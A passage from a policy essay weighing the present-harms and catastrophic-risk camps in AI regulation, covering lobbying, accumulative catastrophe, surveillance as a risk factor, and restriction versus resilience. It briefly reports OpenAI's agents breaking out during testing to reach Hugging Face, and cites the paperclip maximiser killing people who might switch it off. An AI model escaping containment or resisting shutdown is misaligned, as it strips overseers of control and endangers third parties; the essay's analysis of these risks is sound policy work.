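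Companies also fight laws on everyday uses of AI, as the argument from cost implies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, opposed Connecticut's broad AI law, SB 5, at a hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor in May to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The governor signed the bill. Using its own assumptions, the group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue if firms adopt AI faster. Few of the 131 state AI laws it counted for 2025 concern frontier models, so most of the supposed saving would have to come from cancelling other rules.

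But the association was also not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act. Its absence is weak evidence against the idea that the industry is eager for laws on catastrophic risk.

Companies have different interests in AI regulation. A vendor of hiring software has reason to fear a law on bias but not one on frontier models, so it might be glad to see legislators spend a session on rogue models. A frontier developer that sells no hiring tools has the opposite interest. In 2024 Meta's Nick Clegg urged people to leave aside "speculative future risks" and attend to current problems such as detecting AI-generated content. This is the present-harms camp's argument, but it also favoured the rules that would cost Meta less, because the company was then giving away powerful models.

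### Who gains from the quarrel

Clegg's remark comes from Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, an essay by a member of the safety community. It argues that the technology industry is the real opponent of both camps, and that companies like seeing them fight. According to campaigners at the Corporate Europe Observatory, industry and trade associations accounted for two-thirds of the meetings members of the European Parliament held on AI in 2023. Meta had 30 lobbyists working on AI. In US states, Workday, the company Mobley is suing, was helping to shape legislation, and a trade association appeared to have killed an earlier Connecticut bill.

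The essay is convincing about the lobbying but much less so about the claim that companies stir up the quarrel. Its evidence for this claim is Clegg's remark and a rhetorical question about his motives. The two camps had plenty to disagree about without him. Companies could also gain from the quarrel without causing it, for example if a senator hears two groups of experts contradict each other and decides he can wait.

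It also claims that both camps have usually backed the same laws, citing the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order. In 2023 the two camps did ask the EU to impose much the same duties on general-purpose models. The joint opposition to the June 2026 draft is better evidence, because that draft gave one camp a reason to break with the other.

Fight for the Future, a digital rights group best known for campaigns against AI surveillance, would normally count as part of the present-harms camp. It took a similar line in September 2026, when the heads of the frontier companies were calling for a slowdown. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, said that people can't trust "these self-interested billionaires" but should believe that their technology is dangerous. She wanted strict regulation to address both the harm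 companies have already done and harm still to come, without rules that hurt open-source models or entrench the largest firms.

Others on the left drew the opposite lesson from the same week. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, called the reaction a "mass panic" and asked why lawmakers didn't simply use existing laws. They suspected that the companies' heavy spending was the real reason for the proposed slowdown, and warned that letting the biggest firms coordinate it would create a cartel. If badly written catastrophe rules did that, they would harm consumers whether or not the danger was real. Existing laws do allow Mobley's lawsuit, though it is slow, but they gave nobody the power to stop OpenAI's test before its agents reached Hugging Face.

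The camps may not stay united against a common opponent for long. In June, a single draft threatened state laws that each camp valued. The FRONTIER Act now threatens only state laws on catastrophic risk, and the only duties it offers also concern catastrophic risk. Civil rights groups therefore have less reason to fight it and little reason to spend lobbying time helping it pass.

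## Where the two kinds of harm, and the rules against them, connect or conflict

Several researchers argue that some present harms make a catastrophe more likely. If they are right, reducing those harms would help prevent a catastrophe, and civil rights groups, which already fight such harms, would have more reason to support bills on catastrophic risk.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could permanently ruin humanity. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and has a single cause. Her example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent machine that is told to make paperclips and kills people because they might switch it off. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from many smaller disruptions. None is fatal alone, but together they weaken economies, governments and trust until some shock causes a collapse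 from which people can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a handful of technology conglomerates control the most capable AI. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People no longer believe what anyone tells them, so governments struggle to restore order or work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

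The scenario relies on an attack that blacks out three continents, which would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society. So the accumulated harms mostly explain why nobody recovers from it. These harms still matter, since a society that trusts its officials can survive shocks that a divided one can't. But the scenario is a thought experiment and doesn't show how likely such a collapse is.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic also supports the objection, because those economies recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. She answers that the complexity is realistic and that researchers should build simulations and monitoring systems.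 She does not say how a regulator would know that a country was near collapse.

If she is right, the single-incident rule in the American frontier laws has another drawback, because it can't cover an accumulative catastrophe until the final shock. The EU's definition of systemic risk fits her account better because it includes harm to "society as a whole". The Code of Practice's compulsory list also includes harmful manipulation, which is one part of her scenario.

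The argument does little to help Derek Mobley. Kasirzadeh says that not every social risk has existential implications. Discriminatory profiling worsens inequality in her scenario, but events would unfold much the same without it. Someone who accepted her argument would probably fund work on deepfakes, surveillance and insecure power grids before work on hiring software. And anyone who thinks discrimination is wrong in itself doesn't need the argument, and may resent having to mention the end of civilisation to be heard.

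### One chain, link by link

Two years earlier, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, made a related argument using the philosopher Toby Ord's concept of a risk factor. A risk factor need not ruin humanity by itself, but it raises the chance that something else will, or makes people less able to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might push them to use nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how existing AI could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and rogue AI. For instance, software that recommends posts on social media may spread false claims about vaccines, so that fewer people accept vaccination and the next pandemic is worse.

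One of their simplest paths runs from AI surveillance to permanent dictatorship. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, so a dictatorship that nobody could ever escape would count even if it killed no one. The chain has five links, and the evidence gets weaker along the way:

1. **Governments adopt AI surveillance.** The evidence is strong. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found the technology spreading faster, and to more countries, than experts had generally understood. The buyers ranged from closed autocracies to advanced democracies.
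2. **The law fails to restrain them.** The evidence is fairly good. Feldstein found that even democracies with strong legal traditions often fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes.
3. **People who feel watched stop dissenting.** There is some evidence. Kasirzadeh cites research on people who changed their behaviour because they thought someone might be watching, and a 2024 study that found a correlation between self-censorship and AI surveillance in several societies. But a repressive government may both buy cameras and jail its critics, which would produce the same correlation.
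4. **A government turns into a dictatorship, or an existing dictatorship tightens its grip.** This has often happened without AI. Neither paper shows that AI surveillance tipped any country over.
5. **The dictatorship becomes permanent and spreads worldwide.** This is conjecture. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that the technology raises the possibility "regardless of the actual probability".

The evidence covers roughly the steps that might lead to a catastrophe, but not the catastrophe itself. Surveillance, weak legal protection and self-censorship are present harms, and they would justify regulation even if they never led to catastrophe.

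A weak chain could still deserve attention. Suppose the fourth link had a one in ten chance of happening, and the fifth had a one in a hundred chance if the fourth happened. The combined chance would be one in a thousand, ten thousand times the limit that Huw Price suggested for risks to everyone alive. But those odds are invented, and Michael Vermeer's complaint that extinction forecasts rest on assumptions nobody can test applies just as well here. A critic who rejects forecasts of rogue AI for that reason can't consistently rely on this chain.

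Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't rank surveillance high either. They tentatively judge rivalry between states to matter most, because an AI arms race or a war could worsen five of the six sources of existential risk they consider, while surveillance worsens only one. Rivalry between states isn't on Bender and Hanna's list of present harms. Here too, the effects of today's AI that seem most likely to contribute to a catastrophe are not the ones the present-harms camp talks about most.

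Their paper, which sets out to connect the two fields, also reverses the usual distraction argument by suggesting that a present emergency can crowd out preparation for a future one. It lists diverted attention as a risk factor and gives the example of writers who warned during COVID-19 that governments were losing sight of climate change and nuclear proliferation.

### The false binary and the next pound

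In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue that the two camps are largely stereotypes. Like Prunkl and Whittlestone, they reject the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They point out that people on both sides think technology companies don't take responsibility seriously, support many of the same policies, and worry that design mistakes made now will be hard to undo. Many people fit neither stereotype, including open-source developers, security professionals and people in poorer countries who mainly want access to the technology.

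They worry that if people believe the stereotypes, opinions will harden into opposing camps and make it harder to act, as they say happened in the debates over climate change and COVID-19. They recommend that people say publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 reply to the extinction statement, has since done this by admitting that he was wrong about the distraction argument.

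But Bristow and colleagues also concede two real differences. People who fit the safety stereotype think AI that nobody can control is a serious possibility, while those who fit the ethics stereotype think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The groups also have different values. The safety group wants to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics group puts the worst-off first. Bristow and colleagues say these differences drive disputes about urgency and how to divide resources.

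This concession leads to the strongest reply to their argument. Suppose two officials accept every item of common ground, respect each other and vote for the same bills, but one shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction and the other puts it at one in 100,000. Given a million pounds each, they would spend it differently, and neither would be confused. Even if they agreed on the odds, they might disagree about whom to protect first.

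Bristow and colleagues suggest that governments can settle differences over priorities by giving each concern to a separate team. That helps people work side by side, but somebody still has to set each team's budget. Bristow and colleagues also think progress in one field probably means progress in the other, because the two overlap so much. That is only true of work inside the overlap, so the strength of their argument depends on how large the overlap is.

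In an invented example, an office has 100 staff. The work of *z* of them helps against both kinds of harm, and the work of the rest helps against only one. If the "coverage" of a kind of harm is the number of staff whose work helps against it, total coverage is 100 + *z*, because the shared staff count twice.

| Office | Shared staff (*z*) | Present-harms coverage | Catastrophic-risk coverage | Total |
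|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 staff, no shared work | 0 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Same office after moving 20 people | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 staff, 40 of them shared | 40 | 75 | 65 | 140 |
| Same office after moving one specialist | 40 | 74 | 66 | 140 |
| Same 40 shared staff, plus ten new catastrophic-risk specialists | 40 | 75 | 75 | 150 |

In an office with no shared work, raising the number of staff on catastrophic risk from 30 to 50 cuts the number on present harms from 70 to 50. If 40 staff work on both, alongside 35 specialists in present harms and 25 in catastrophic risk, then 75 people cover present harms and 65 cover catastrophic risk, more than in the first office. But moving a specialist from one side to the other still reduces coverage of one by as much as it increases coverage of the other.

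So Bristow and colleagues could be right that both camps gain by cooperating, and their critics could also be right that the camps compete for the next specialist. With new funding, existing work loses nothing, as the last row shows, although the camps could still argue about who should get the ten new posts.

The illustration assumes that a shared worker is as useful for each aim as a specialist. If shared staff were only 80% as useful, total coverage in the third row would fall from 140 to 124. If they were half as useful, it would be 100, and sharing would gain nothing. Someone who maintains a database of AI incidents might be as useful as two specialists, but a virologist who also audits hiring software probably wouldn't be.

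### Which rules do shared work

As with staff, some rules can protect against both kinds of harm, others help with one and don't affect the other, and a few help with one but make the other worse.

| Instrument | Legal example | What it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, disrupted infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law | Both |
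| Outside audits | California's AB 1405 registers AI auditors whichever harm they look for | Both, if the audit itself covers both |
| Whistleblower protection | Illinois's SB 315 protects staff whose job involves critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risk as written, but could serve both |
| Liability | Mobley's lawsuit against Workday under anti-discrimination law | Mostly present harms |
| Use bans | The EU ban on scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases | Present harms, and perhaps catastrophic risk |
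| Licensing | China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Whatever the licence tests for, at a cost in concentrated power |
| Limits on open models | The EU AI Act's stricter treatment of open models with systemic risk | Catastrophic risk, partly at the expense of present harms |

Reporting, audits and whistleblower protection can address both present harms and catastrophic risks with little extra effort, because much of the administration is the same. An agency needs a form, a confidential channel and somebody to read the reports, and adding another kind of harm mostly means rewriting a definition. Illinois could protect an engineer who discovers that a model marks down disabled applicants without weakening protection for a colleague who reports a stolen model.

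Many countries lack the machinery altogether. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. (The conference is a Beijing-based organisation, and contributors to the report included employees of Alibaba and Huawei, but the project also had a co-leader from Cambridge.)

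Reporting is less useful against catastrophe because it works by learning from harm. An agency that receives fifty complaints about one hiring tool can stop it before it rejects the next thousand people, but nobody can learn from an extinction. The World Internet Conference report therefore recommends responding quickly to frequent harms and, where the damage might be irreversible, testing systems before release and having a way to shut them down. Reporting helps against catastrophe mainly through near misses like the Hugging Face break-in, which the American laws cover poorly.

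Audits are only partly shared. The two kinds of auditor can follow the same rules on independence, but they need different expertise.

Liability works if somebody survives to sue and the defendant can pay. Mobley can sue Workday, though the case is slow. A developer whose model caused hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would go bankrupt long before it paid in full, so the threat of lawsuits would deter it less than it should. Lawmakers can also trade liability away, as the 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have done.

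Bans on particular uses of AI mostly help people who are already at risk. A ban on scraping images of faces doesn't affect a model being tested in a laboratory, but it blocks the first step by which surveillance could lead to catastrophe. Anyone who finds that sequence convincing should count the ban as protection against catastrophe too. The ban takes nothing from catastrophic-risk work except officials' time.

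Under licensing, a company needs official permission before it releases a model. Since August 2023, China has required companies to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if they offer the public generative AI that could influence public opinion. In practice, regulators have treated this as a requirement for approval before launch. The rules also require companies to take steps against discrimination, so licensing can address present harms as well as catastrophic risks. But they require content to reflect "core socialist values" too, so regulators who can refuse dangerous models can also refuse models whose output criticises the government.

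The EU withdraws its concessions to open models once a model has systemic risk, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But open models let outside researchers test for bias without asking the developer's permission, and let small firms avoid depending on a large one. They also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate the July break-in.

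### Restricting powerful models or withstanding them

The sharpest conflict comes when a government goes further and allows only a few closely supervised firms to build or release the most powerful models. Fewer criminals could then get hold of these models, but employers, schools and governments would depend on the same few companies, and nobody else could legally build a rival.

This is a problem for the catastrophic-risk camp as well, if Kasirzadeh is right that catastrophes can accumulate. For decisive risks she recommends central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and for accumulative risks a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find. She calls the two approaches complementary, which is true as long as the central body only monitors AI development. If it also decides who may build powerful models, it helps create the concentration of AI in a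 few companies that makes her 2040 scenario so fragile.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made one of the best-known cases against restricting AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They think people can keep control of it without drastic measures. To guard against catastrophe, they recommend resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that drastic interventions designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, because the main dangers would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

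The journalist Derek Thompson disagreed, concluding in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI isn't normal. He argued that new abilities emerge that even the developers don't foresee, and that this could justify the government in stopping companies from selling dangerous products.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens those who wouldn't cause the harm themselves, and bypasses the normal process of making law. They accept that such measures are sometimes right, but want stronger reasons for them.

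Their main objection is the practical one that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, which bombs need and which is hard to get. That scarcity is part of the reason nuclear non-proliferation worked, at enormous cost. The basic techniques of AI are public, and by their estimate open models trail the most capable closed ones by months. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps even the movement of researchers. They also call the strategy brittle, because a much cheaper way to train models would break the barrier all at once and leave a society that relied on it with no other defence.

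They cite the history of encryption. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later backed down, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

Under their alternative, governments would pay for security testing at hospitals, schools and power companies, reward people who report flaws, and screen orders for synthetic biology materials. They note that for years automated tools have been far better than people at finding some software flaws. Anyone can download these tools, and defenders have made good use of them. They admit that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

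Most of these measures would reduce both kinds of harm. A hospital that fixes its software is safer from ordinary extortionists now and from rogue AI agents later. But resilience does nothing about biased hiring software, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it needs many agencies to cooperate and spend money, which the American government does badly. If officials neither restrict models nor strengthen defences, the case for resilience becomes an excuse for doing nothing.

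The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the catastrophic-risk camp, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of AI. It predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, and will eventually be able to do things they assume it can't. Their defences need time to work, and a power company, for example, can take months to fix a flaw. If an AI system finds new flaws faster than that, resilience could fail just when it matters most. Recovering from harm is also no answer to Price's worry about errors that nobody survives to correct.

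This reply is strong if the prediction is right, but the prediction is very uncertain. Even if the prediction is right, that doesn't show that restriction would work. A self-improving system would most likely appear inside one of the permitted firms, and stopping everyone else from building one wouldn't control that system.

The Hugging Face attack illustrates this. OpenAI would presumably be among the first companies to get a licence under any such scheme, yet its agents broke out during its own tests. No limit on public release would have stopped them, but closer supervision of the tests or better defences at Hugging Face might have. Hugging Face recovered quickly, which supports the case for resilience, but the attack was small compared with what the catastrophic-risk camp fears.

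The two sides also agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor say both sides support transparency, audits and legal protection for outside researchers who test models. They regard American controls on chip exports as modest. They also think good pre-release testing could give defenders time to prepare.

The FRONTIER Act's power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk is an intermediate case. It is precautionary, and it burdens a developer who may have intended no harm. But Congress would have granted it through ordinary legislation, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's standards it is less extraordinary than an emergency order. It would also concentrate power less than licensing only a few firms, because officials could restrict a particular model but not choose who may build the next one.
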